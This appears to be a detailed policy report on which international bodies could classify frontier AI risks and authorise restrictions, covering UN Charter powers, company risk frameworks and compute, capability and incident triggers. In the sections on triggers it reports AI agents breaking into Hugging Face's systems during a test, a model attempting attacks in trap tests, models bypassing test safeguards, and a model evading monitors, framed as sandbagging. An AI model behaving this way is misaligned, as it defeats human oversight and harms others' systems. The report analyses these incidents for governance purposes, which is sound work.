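# Which international bodies may classify AI risks and authorise restrictions on frontier systems

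## The decisions at issue and the bodies that could take them

A frontier system is an AI model, or a product built on one, at or near the highest capability reached at the time. To classify a system is to find officially that it belongs to a stated category of risk. Several international bodies now discuss the dangers of frontier systems, but none with worldwide membership has an express mandate to classify them and then restrict what their developers may do with them. The power to restrict comes mainly from national law and, for companies that sell in Europe, from European Union law.

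The discussion has nonetheless grown quickly. In September 2026, 128 of the 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's annual debate mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). That same week, the Security Council held its first meeting dedicated to the safety risks of increasingly capable systems. Two days before that meeting, 22 leaders from 20 states and the European Commission signed a joint statement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They were responding to incidents in which AI systems had bypassed the safeguards of their own tests and gained access to other people's computers. The statement is not binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders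 call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it.

The idea of a world authority over frontier AI systems became a subject of wide public debate in 2023. *Governance of superintelligence*, a blog post by OpenAI's leaders on 22 May, argued that projects to build AI far more capable than any then in existence would need to answer to an international authority if they passed a threshold of capability or computing power. According to TIME, this authority would carry out inspections and audits, check whether developers met safety standards, and limit how widely they could deploy their systems and how securely they had to guard them. The model was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to help ensure that states without nuclear weapons do not build them. António Guterres, the UN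 Secretary-General, said in June that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. Russia's delegate told the Security Council in July that his country opposed supranational oversight bodies for AI. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy and a historian of nuclear diplomacy, did not believe that anyone could replicate the IAEA for AI. Aki Enkenberg of Finland's foreign ministry thought it hasty to plan an agency before checking whether existing UN bodies left a gap.

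Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, has since become one of the idea's main sponsors. According to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), he would personally prefer a new institution like the IAEA within the UN, but left the form open because some governments have reservations about the UN. Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister and the other sponsor, also compared the proposed body to the IAEA in Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The text they signed is more modest than OpenAI's. It invites UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification (checking by an outsider that a party keeps a rule) and convene states when a system crosses a capability threshold. It omits the power to restrict deployment, which OpenAI had listed explicitly.

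### Five decisions

The single authority OpenAI imagined would have inspected, tested and restricted AI systems, but these are separate decisions. Suppose, for example, that a company finishes a model, and outside testers report that it can break into hospital networks without human help.

Someone must first establish the facts, including whether the testers ran the model as customers would get it or with its safeguards switched off, and whether a second team can repeat the result. Classification then determines whether those facts place the model in a category such as "critical cyber capability". The category must be defined before the model appears, or the finding will look like a verdict on one company. Authorisation gives a measure its legal force. The measure might limit the model to vetted security firms or stop its release altogether. Enforcement means checking that the company obeys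 and penalising it if it does not. If the facts change, for example because the company adds a safeguard that testers cannot get round, somebody has to review the measure and keep, narrow or lift it.

A declaration of a threat is a formal finding that a particular situation is dangerous enough to permit measures. It is separate from classification. A model in the highest risk category could stay in a well-guarded laboratory for years without giving grounds for a declaration, but if criminals stole a less capable model, the theft might provide them within a day.

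Most of what experts and executives asked of the Security Council in September 2026 concerned facts and classification. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and fast systems for reporting and classifying incidents. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, went further towards rules by calling for narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, alongside systems for evaluation and verification.

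One body need not take all five decisions, because each has different requirements. Testers need skill and access to the model. Hausenloy and Dennis (2023), in *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, observed that a few private companies, mostly American, held most of the safety expertise and computing power, which limited what the UN could regulate. They advised that a UN institution should build norms and consensus and not attempt technical regulation. Authorisation requires legal power, which no laboratory has. Enforcement requires regulators and courts with power over the company. A review is more credible when the people who conduct it did not impose the measure.

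Some of this division already exists. The General Assembly has a panel of 40 experts who assess evidence on AI and publish an annual report, but they cannot impose restrictions. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes an emerging arrangement in which the UN coordinates, standards bodies write technical requirements, governments make and enforce the rules, and independent evaluators check compliance. In September 2026, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN convention on AI safeguards and pointed to the International Telecommunication Union as a model for technical standards and the IAEA as a model for verification.

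Dividing the work among several bodies causes delay, and one body may find a danger that the next declines to act on. Concentrating it in one body also has drawbacks. In June 2026, after a report that users could bypass a safeguard, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. Biometric Update noted that the episode left unclear what evidence supported the restriction and how anyone could have reviewed it. A single government can act quickly, but that does not replace assessing the danger or reviewing the restriction.

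### Who is bound, and how a duty reaches a company

Addressees are legally obliged to comply with a binding decision, but they can decline to follow a recommendation without breaking the law. A government that wants to legislate can use a recommendation's wording and cite it against domestic critics, but a recommendation cannot stop a release that a company and its government both want.

International bodies get their power to bind from states. A treaty binds only the states that have consented to it, usually by signing and then ratifying. Some treaties also set up a body whose later decisions the members promise in advance to carry out. The UN Charter does this for the Security Council, so a state can be bound by a decision it would have voted against. No state has expressly made such a promise for AI, and the United States, whose government matters most here, says it will not. President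 Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026 that his country would have no part in a "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports that his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had said much the same at the UN a year earlier. A new treaty could therefore bind a hundred states but not the host states, whose law governs the developers or the data centres they use.

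Treaties and UN decisions normally address governments, so a state that has consented must still act under its own law to restrict a company. Suppose, in the hospital example, that a treaty council orders a halt to the model's release. The host state then has a duty to stop the release, and its government must find a statute that lets it do so or ask its parliament for one. Under that statute, a regulator issues an order to the company, and a court can fine the company for ignoring it. If there is no such statute, the state is in breach of its duty, but the company has done nothing wrong under its own country's law. The halt must also take effect before copies of the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) leave the developer's control, because nobody can recall them afterwards.

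European Union law shortens this path, since an EU regulation binds companies without a national statute. Another approach relies on market access. According to TIME, an August 2023 white paper by academic and non-profit researchers and Microsoft proposed that an international organisation certify whole jurisdictions. Member governments would admit AI companies to their markets only from jurisdictions that met the standards, and would restrict exports of inputs such as chips to jurisdictions that did not. Robert Trager, one of its lead authors, argued that powerful countries would accept this more readily than inspectors inside their laboratories. The scheme still depends on national law, but this includes the law of the states where companies sell their products, which gives a reluctant host state a reason to join. It is much less clear whether that reason would be enough for a state that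 also makes most of the chips.

### The bodies

The **General Assembly** is the UN's deliberative body, and it mostly makes recommendations. All 193 member states have one vote each. It can also create other bodies, as it did with the scientific panel. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that members voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's experts, with the United States and Paraguay against.

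The **Security Council** is a 15-member executive body that can take operative decisions without convening the full UN membership. It can bind every UN member once it finds a threat to international peace, but any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) can veto a decision that otherwise has enough votes. The Express Tribune's *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* (2023) reported the Council's first meeting on AI, held in July 2023. Autonomous weapons had first come up at the UN ten years earlier.

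A **treaty organisation** is a permanent body that states set up to run a treaty. Typically, a conference of all the parties sets policy and the budget, a smaller executive council makes decisions between the conference's sessions, and a secretariat of permanent staff collects information and may send inspectors. The IAEA is organised roughly this way. No such organisation exists for frontier AI.

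The **European Union** can make law for its 27 member states in fields where they have agreed to give it that power. Its AI Act applies to companies that offer models on the European market, wherever they are headquartered. The European Commission, the Union's executive arm, supervises the makers of the most capable models.

**Informal groups** have no founding treaty and cannot bind anyone; their members use their own laws to carry out what they agree. This category includes the G7 and G20 groups of large economies, the 22 signatories of September 2026, and the arrangement on AI incidents that the United States and China reached that month. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), Støre described the UN as broad and the G7 and G20 as more focused places to advance the discussion, and Britain has promised to put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency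 in 2027.

### Breadth against force

A choice among these bodies involves a trade. Wide membership is supposed to bring consent and legitimacy, and narrow membership speed and force.

The argument for broad membership rests partly on developing countries' suspicion of AI safety efforts. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation took part in negotiating the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation. She told Mark Leon Goldberg in an interview that developing countries had pushed back against talk of AI safety. They asked whether safety was a way of denying them access, and whether another arrangement like the nuclear non-proliferation treaty was coming. A restriction from a small group of rich states would confirm that fear. In support of Singapore's convention, the legislators' network Parliamentarians for Global Action also points out that countries without large AI companies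 run their public services on models they had no part in shaping.

However, universal agreement takes time. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said in July 2026 that governments need not wait for all 193 members before protecting children from AI (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights organisation, was harsher about the September statement. He said that a worldwide agreement would take years, while the EU and the US government could hold the leading companies to account today by enforcing existing laws (cash.ch, *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*).

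Neither the General Assembly's broad support nor the Security Council's power to enforce is as dependable as it sounds. In November 2026 a committee of the whole General Assembly voted on a mild Russian draft that mainly affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported that it passed by only 79 votes to 57. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural, so the count overstates the disagreement about substance, but a majority of that size is weak support for anything stricter. The Security Council can use its enforcement powers only when no permanent member objects, and two of the five have spoken against international control of AI, Russia in 2023 and the United States repeatedly since.

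Both claims can be checked against existing cases. The international bodies for health, nuclear energy, chemical weapons and aviation have combined large assemblies with small councils for decades. The EU and the US government have begun to apply their own rules to AI companies without waiting for an international assembly or council to act.

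## How AI risks are assessed and classified today

A body that wants to restrict an AI model needs an assessment of the model's risks, and most assessments of frontier systems now come from the companies that build them. Since 2023, governments and the UN have set up their own assessors. These assessors rely largely on what the companies show them, and their findings do not automatically lead to restrictions.

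### The companies' own levels

OpenAI grades its models on its own scale, set out in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to improve itself. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A model is rated High if it significantly increases an existing danger of severe harm, and the company may release it only with adequate safeguards. A model is rated Critical if it creates a new kind of danger, and it then needs safeguards even during development.

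In cybersecurity, a model counts as Critical if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems, and write working attacks on them, without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had rated an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. By 1 September it had classified Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. In tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and used them to run commands on the computer running it. It also combined several flaws in a hardened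 operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

In the same announcement, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. When testers tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Other layers, such as automatic classifiers, would have to catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve. OpenAI released the model two days later.

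At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. Outside testers take part if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. One company therefore defined the category, tested the model, placed it in the category and judged the remaining risk acceptable. The company also keeps the public record, and on 22 September OpenAI (2026) added a note to Astra's system card (the safety report published with a model) saying it had updated some of its tests of the model's behaviour.

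OpenAI did not act as if it was trying to avoid an unfavourable risk label. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. The greater weakness is in what the label commits the company to do. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it expected to revise the framework before any model reached that level. It paused some training for two weeks after a security incident in July, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, four days before the designation. OpenAI says new safety requirements were in place by then. Outsiders could dispute this but had no power to overrule it. The framework also lets the company relax its safeguards if a competitor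 releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones, provided that it announces the change, stays more protective than the competitor and judges that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise.

Anthropic has a comparable scale for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 capabilities concern making known weapons, and CB-2 capabilities concern making new ones. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It also treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as CB-1 at its release and gave it the same protections as Opus 5.

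The boundary between the two levels is uncertain. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, a system card that also covers the model Mythos 5, reports that CB-2 had not been reached, but the company called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Whether such help amounts to CB-2 depends on the definition, which Anthropic had already reworded. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old definition covered assistance to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new one requires a model to be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but a model that greatly speeds up a competent team without replacing its best scientist seems to fit the old wording better than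 the new.

Outsiders can only partly check such a finding. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* used public evidence to assess Anthropic's conclusion that a later model, Mythos 5.1, had not reached CB-2. It found that the conclusion rested mostly on sessions in which people tried to get dangerous help and the model failed to supply good strategic judgement or expert-level ideas. Readers can check whether Anthropic's reasoning follows from those sessions, but not whether a more skilled team would have got more help from the model.

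Disclosure laws give these levels some legal weight, but the levels are not legal categories. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with a California law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. The framework's top tier for cyberattacks repeats the company's own definition of Critical almost word for word. But the framework sets a much lower threshold for harm, covering risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. The law thus widens the range of harms that OpenAI must consider, although OpenAI still decides how capable a model has to be to reach each tier.

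### Government testers and expert panels

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests frontier models under agreements with their developers, in some cases before release. No British statute obliges a company to hand over an unreleased model, and a bad result does not by itself stop a release. The institute can report its findings to ministers and the public, but any further action is up to the developer or a regulator with separate powers.

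An agreement with an AI company can give testers access long before a parliament would pass a law, but the company sets the terms. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), some laws now require disclosures, but government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The report states that without independent testing of the kind that exists for medicines and aircraft, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Outsiders also need deeper access to use some methods. For example, a tool that tries to detect dishonesty from a model's internal activity needs data that users of a closed model never see. Most governments, even in rich countries, also lack the technical staff to keep up.

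Internationally, experts mainly summarise existing evidence. The states that met at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley in England commissioned a regular scientific review. Its second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), drew on more than 100 experts. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich economies) each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the content. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, as the Australian Government notes in its introduction for Australian readers, *International AI safety report 2026* (2025). Governments can cite the review when they propose laws, but they are not required to respond to it.

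The UN's counterpart is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN General Assembly set out the panel's mandate in the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), adopted without a vote on 26 August. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years. They synthesise existing research in an annual report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and may add briefs on particular topics. Military AI is outside their remit. The resolution doesn't give the panel a right to question companies, obtain their test results or examine models, and it includes no procedure for rating models.

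Several rules protect the panel's independence, though not completely. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, but a job at an AI company does not disqualify them. The secretariat must work within existing UN resources. The Assembly encourages states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which must be public.

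The consensus of August 2025 broke down over the choice of members, in a February 2026 vote that the United States and Paraguay lost. The US delegate, Lovelace, said that the country would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained that the selection lacked transparency, according to Inquirer. Guterres said that the 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's technology office.

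The objection about authority is misplaced, since the panel has no authority over states or companies. The complaint about transparency is stronger, because the Secretary-General recommends the list of names on which the Assembly votes. But the resolution sets out that procedure, and the United States had not called for a vote on the resolution six months earlier. The United States, China and Germany each have two members on the panel, the most the rules allow.

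The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and the first comprehensive one is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). The panel found that leading developers had begun to restrict models that exceed risk thresholds, but that they define these thresholds themselves, with no standard tests or outside verification. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument for AI, few of which measure their own effects. It also described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments must act on weak evidence or wait for better evidence that may arrive too late.

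The United Nations panel's caution about biological and chemical weapons contrasts with the companies' ratings. The panel reported studies showing that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and use engineered biological agents, but it listed the malicious use of such technologies by non-state groups among the subjects on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions. Anthropic has to decide whether each new model crosses its CB-2 threshold, whether or not the science is settled. Its ratings may still be correct, but a government that wrote them into law would be relying on judgements made under a deadline.

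The panel's work is also partly political. The panel calls its mandate strictly scientific, but it assumes that the UN is the foremost forum for cross-border risks of this scale, and describes a UN platform as a promising place for talks between developers, governments and scientists. Those views are reasonable, but a government that prefers the G7 or bilateral talks would not regard them as scientific findings.

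### Compute, capability and incidents as triggers

A rule needs a trigger, which is an event or measurement that puts a model in a category. Regulators and companies use three: the amount of computation used in training, the capabilities found in testing, and past incidents. Each produces both false alarms and misses.

Training compute is the easiest criterion to check because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and nobody has to run the model. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) has high-impact capabilities. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, this gives 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU threshold.

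The threshold produces a false alarm if the developer of the larger model chose its training data badly and the result is worse than models already on sale. The smaller model could also acquire dangerous skills without reaching the threshold if it was trained on the answers of a much stronger model that had them, which is called distillation. This second problem has probably grown. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before. Its framework therefore covers distilled models if their capabilities jump unexpectedly.

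Capability tests are more directly relevant to risk, but they are hard to interpret. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can write attacks on known software flaws. Such a score can be a false alarm, because the model may have seen the answers in training. To check for this, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra still did far better than Sol, which suggests that its skill was real. OpenAI also deliberately accepts some false alarms. It has treated models as over a threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had crossed it but could not rule this out.

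A capable model may also underperform in tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when staff pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could do this without the monitors noticing. A regulator who relied on such a test would miss the danger. These findings come largely from experiments in which testers told the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. Even so, a low score is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

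An incident shows that a danger is real, but a rule that waits for one acts too late for the victims and may miss the most dangerous model. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber test. OpenAI says that Astra, the only model it rates Critical, played no part, so such a rule would have missed it. The rule could also have restricted OpenAI's public products, although OpenAI concluded from later tests that their safeguards at the time would have prevented the break-in. If that is right, the restriction would have targeted versions that could not have repeated the incident.

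Assessments of capability and conduct can also lead to opposite conclusions about which model is riskier. OpenAI later simulated the kind of test that led to the break-in and set traps to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. Without its normal safeguards, Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. A regulator who looked only at capability would still worry more about Astra, even though Sol behaved worse in these tests.

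The three triggers work better in sequence than as alternatives. A regulator can use compute to choose which models to test, then classify them by their test results. It can review a classification after an incident, provided that somebody is required to report it. Makers of high-risk AI systems in the EU will have to report serious incidents, and the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology maintain independent incident databases. Distilled models would still fall below the compute threshold, so a regulator would also need the power to call in models below it for testing.

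### Separating the science from the decision

The UN panel reflects a common view that scientists should establish the facts and politicians should decide what to do about them. If one body does both, governments that oppose a restriction have a reason to dispute the evidence, and experts have a reason to soften findings that they expect to have expensive consequences. The same problem exists inside companies. At OpenAI, the group that assesses whether safeguards are sufficient reports to the leaders who decide whether to sell the model.

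Under the UN's arrangement, governments cannot rewrite the panel's text line by line, because the panel's members control the content. Governments can still apply pressure more slowly. The General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel's mandate when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in the session that begins in 2027, and donors can stop their voluntary contributions.

The panel is independent, but it had no right to Astra's test records or to a version without safeguards. Its members could read what OpenAI published about the model, but an ordinary account would have given them a version designed to refuse the requests they needed to test. The panel also reports once a year, whereas Astra went from a first warning to release in 27 days. The panel could issue a brief on a single model's risks more quickly, but only from evidence that others had chosen to publish.

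Experts can estimate how much a model would help an attacker, but machine learning expertise is not enough to decide whether a risk category should start at 50 deaths or at thousands. That depends on how much risk people should have to bear, and elected governments have a better claim to decide it than a company or a panel of scientists. Legislators have set some thresholds for harm and compute, and companies have set most of the others.

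None of this justifies letting politicians write the findings. Inspectors could have the right to enter a laboratory and run their own tests without having any say over what happens to the model afterwards. A developer might object that this access would expose trade secrets or spread knowledge of how to attack hospitals and banks. Both concerns are serious, so inspectors would need strict rules on secrecy and security. The right of entry has to come from a law that binds the company. The General Assembly cannot create it by giving its panel a stronger mandate.

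## What the UN General Assembly can declare

The General Assembly cannot require laboratories to give its panel access because, with few exceptions, it cannot impose duties on states, let alone on companies. The UN Charter allows it to discuss almost any subject and make recommendations about it. A majority of its members could call a model dangerous and ask every government to keep it off the market, but no government would have to comply.

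### Powers under the Charter

Article 10 of the UN Charter allows the General Assembly to take up any matter within the Charter's scope. Article 14 covers any situation, whatever its origin, that is likely to harm the general welfare or friendly relations among nations. Under Articles 11 and 13, the Assembly may also recommend principles for keeping the peace and start studies to develop international law. An AI model that can break into hospital networks would fall under several of these provisions, so the Assembly needs no new mandate to give an opinion on such a model.

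Two provisions of the UN Charter protect the Security Council's role. Under Article 11, the Assembly must refer to the Council any question of peace and security that requires "action". The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, held in 1962 that this means coercive action, so the Assembly may still recommend measures. Under Article 12, the Assembly may not make a recommendation on a dispute or situation while the Council is dealing with it, unless the Council asks, but members may still discuss the matter.

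The Assembly has often made recommendations on conflicts that the Council was also handling, and the Court accepted this practice in 2004, although a strict reading of Article 12 would let the Council prevent such recommendations by keeping a subject under active consideration. General resolutions on AI are even less open to objection under Article 12 because they do not concern a particular dispute. On 24 November 2026, Guterres spoke about AI in a Council debate on technology and conflict, and an Assembly committee voted on an AI resolution the same day.

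Under Article 18 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly decides ordinary questions by a simple majority and important ones, including recommendations on international peace and security, by two-thirds. Only votes for and against count. If 136 states vote yes or no, an ordinary resolution needs 69 votes to pass and an important one needs 91. Sponsors therefore have a reason to present an AI resolution as a matter of development rather than security, even if they are worried about security.

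The Assembly's main binding powers concern the UN itself. It approves the budget by a two-thirds majority, and members must pay the shares it assigns them. It could therefore create an AI testing office and oblige every member, including the United States, to help fund it. This would give the office a steadier income than the voluntary contributions that partly fund the scientific panel. The office would still need permission from the host state or the company to test an unreleased model.

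### What a resolution can do without binding anyone

The Assembly has already named one danger from AI. In late 2025 it adopted a non-binding resolution that "demanded" that humans keep control of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. Six of the nine states with nuclear weapons voted against it: Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States.

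The vote is also a poor guide to what those states do. Britain, France and the United States had said in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A government can accept a rule and still object to the Assembly's wording or to the precedent. Over time, resolutions can help show that states regard a practice as legally required, which is part of how customary international law develops. But resolutions would be weak evidence of a customary rule on frontier systems if the states that host the developers kept voting against them.

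The Assembly can also create bodies, as it did in August 2025 with the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, Iraq urged support for the text on behalf of the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries. Iraq also warned others not to mistake the bloc's flexibility for a retreat from its priorities, which included help building AI capacity and a meaningful part in AI decisions.

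A majority can open treaty negotiations even if powerful states object. In December 2016 the Assembly decided to start talks on a ban on nuclear weapons, and 122 states adopted the treaty the following July. No nuclear-armed state has joined it. Supporters of an AI treaty could follow the same route, but the states that host the main AI developers might also stay out.

The Assembly may also ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on a legal question. It did this on climate change in 2023, and the Court answered in July 2025. In a follow-up resolution, the Assembly described the opinion as "an authoritative contribution to the clarification of existing international law", as the United Nations reported, and called on states to comply with the obligations the Court had identified. On AI, the Assembly could ask whether a state must stop a developer on its territory from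 causing serious harm abroad. The Court would need evidence gathered by others to decide whether a particular model was dangerous, and its opinion would not be binding. But an opinion that such a duty already exists would be harder for a host state to dismiss than another recommendation.

### When the Security Council is blocked

Suppose the host state, a permanent member of the Security Council, vetoes a draft resolution to halt the release of the hospital-hacking model. The Assembly can then take up the matter through two procedures.

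General Assembly resolution 76/262, adopted without a vote in April 2022, requires the Assembly's president to call a debate within ten working days of any veto, unless the Assembly is already meeting in an emergency special session on the same situation. The resolution invites the Council to send a report at least 72 hours beforehand and puts the state that cast the veto near the front of the speakers' list. That state need not attend or give its reasons, and the debate need not end in a resolution. If the sponsors withdraw a draft because a veto is threatened, no debate is required.

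The Uniting for Peace resolution (377 A of 1950) lets the Assembly recommend collective measures when disagreement among the permanent members stops the Security Council from acting on an apparent threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression. If the Assembly is not in session, nine Council members or a majority of all UN members can call an emergency special session within 24 hours. The Council's vote to call one is procedural, so no permanent member can veto it.

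The 1950 Uniting for Peace resolution allows the Assembly to recommend armed force only for a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. A dangerous model would more plausibly count as a threat to the peace, for which the Assembly could recommend measures short of force. It could ask states to keep the model out of their markets, refuse to host it in their data centres or stop supplying chips to its developer. Each government would decide whether to comply, and the developer's home state could still permit the release.

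The effect of an Assembly recommendation depends heavily on the states involved. In 1956, after Britain and France had vetoed Council drafts on the Suez crisis, the Assembly called for a ceasefire and created a peacekeeping force. Both countries withdrew within weeks, but they were also under heavy financial pressure from the United States. In 2022, five days after a Russian veto, the Assembly voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia withdraw from Ukraine, but Russia did not. If the United States opposed a recommendation on a frontier system, the result would probably be closer to the second case, because the country with the most leverage over the developer would be refusing to act.

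Both procedures can make a refusal more embarrassing and help willing states coordinate, which might matter to a company that earns much of its revenue abroad. But they cannot override the veto, oblige a government to restrict a model, compel a company to hand over test results or give inspectors access to a data centre.

### The Global Dialogue and Guterres's framework

The Assembly's work on AI includes the Global Dialogue, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026). All UN members may attend, and companies, academics and civil society groups can register. The scientific panel presents its assessment at each session, according to Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*.

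The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the Dialogue's first session after six months of consultations. IT-Online reported that Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador, hoped it would "spark AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the city where states signed the UN Charter in 1945. According to the United Nations, participants discuss four groups of topics, and their suggestions feed into a summary by the co-chairs. A summary can record support for a common definition of a dangerous capability, but it does not commit any government to use that definition, and the Dialogue has no procedure for applying it to a model.

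The Assembly has an informal plenary on 15 December 2026, where states exchange views without adopting resolutions. The second Dialogue follows in New York in May 2027. Both could help governments find common ground, but the Assembly itself would have to make any formal decision.

On 23 November 2026, at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres called on states to develop, within a year, a "multilateral framework for AI risk management, backed by independent and credible oversight" (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). He also said the summit was a chance to strengthen national approaches through comparable assessments, common terms and shared lessons from serious incidents (WAM, *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that states should also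 agree on baselines for frontier systems and on the safeguards their risks require (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

Much of this concerns evidence and classification. If two countries tested the same model today, they might use different tests and different words for the same result. A common method would let them compare findings and help countries without their own testers make more use of work done elsewhere. The proposal is less clear about what happens after a bad result. Guterres told the Council that AI companies should be as accountable as the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear technology. National regulators in those industries can refuse a licence, but a framework of principles would give no one that power unless governments also passed laws.

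According to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”*, the organisers of the Bridgetown summit did not intend it to adopt a treaty or binding rules, and Gill said the future framework should help each country build its own ways of assessing and managing risk. He also said that high-income countries had about 500 teams able to respond to AI incidents, while low-income countries had six. A common risk classification would be of little use to a country with nobody to act on it.

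The timetable is ambitious, and Guterres will not be in office to promote it because his term ends on 31 December 2026. He said he would advise his successor to give special attention to the control of AI. The next Secretary-General can propose a text and lend staff to the negotiations, but member states have to agree on the text.

### The vote of November 2026

The day after Guterres's appeal, the Assembly's Second Committee approved Russia's AI draft by 79 votes to 57, a split that shows how hard that agreement may be. The committee handles economic and development questions and includes all 193 members. EconoTimes dates the vote to 25 November, but Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) appeared before midnight on 24 November, New York time.

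Reports differ on the number of abstentions. Sputnik and CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ*, which relied on a Russian diplomat, give 42. EconoTimes gives 47 and credits a UN press release. It also gives 47 for a trade vote in the same committee, so one number may have been copied into the wrong place. But turnout makes 47 more likely. With 47 abstentions, 183 states took part in the AI vote, compared with 184 in the trade vote and 183 in one on sand and dust storms, while 42 would bring the total to 178. The outcome of the AI vote is the same with either figure.

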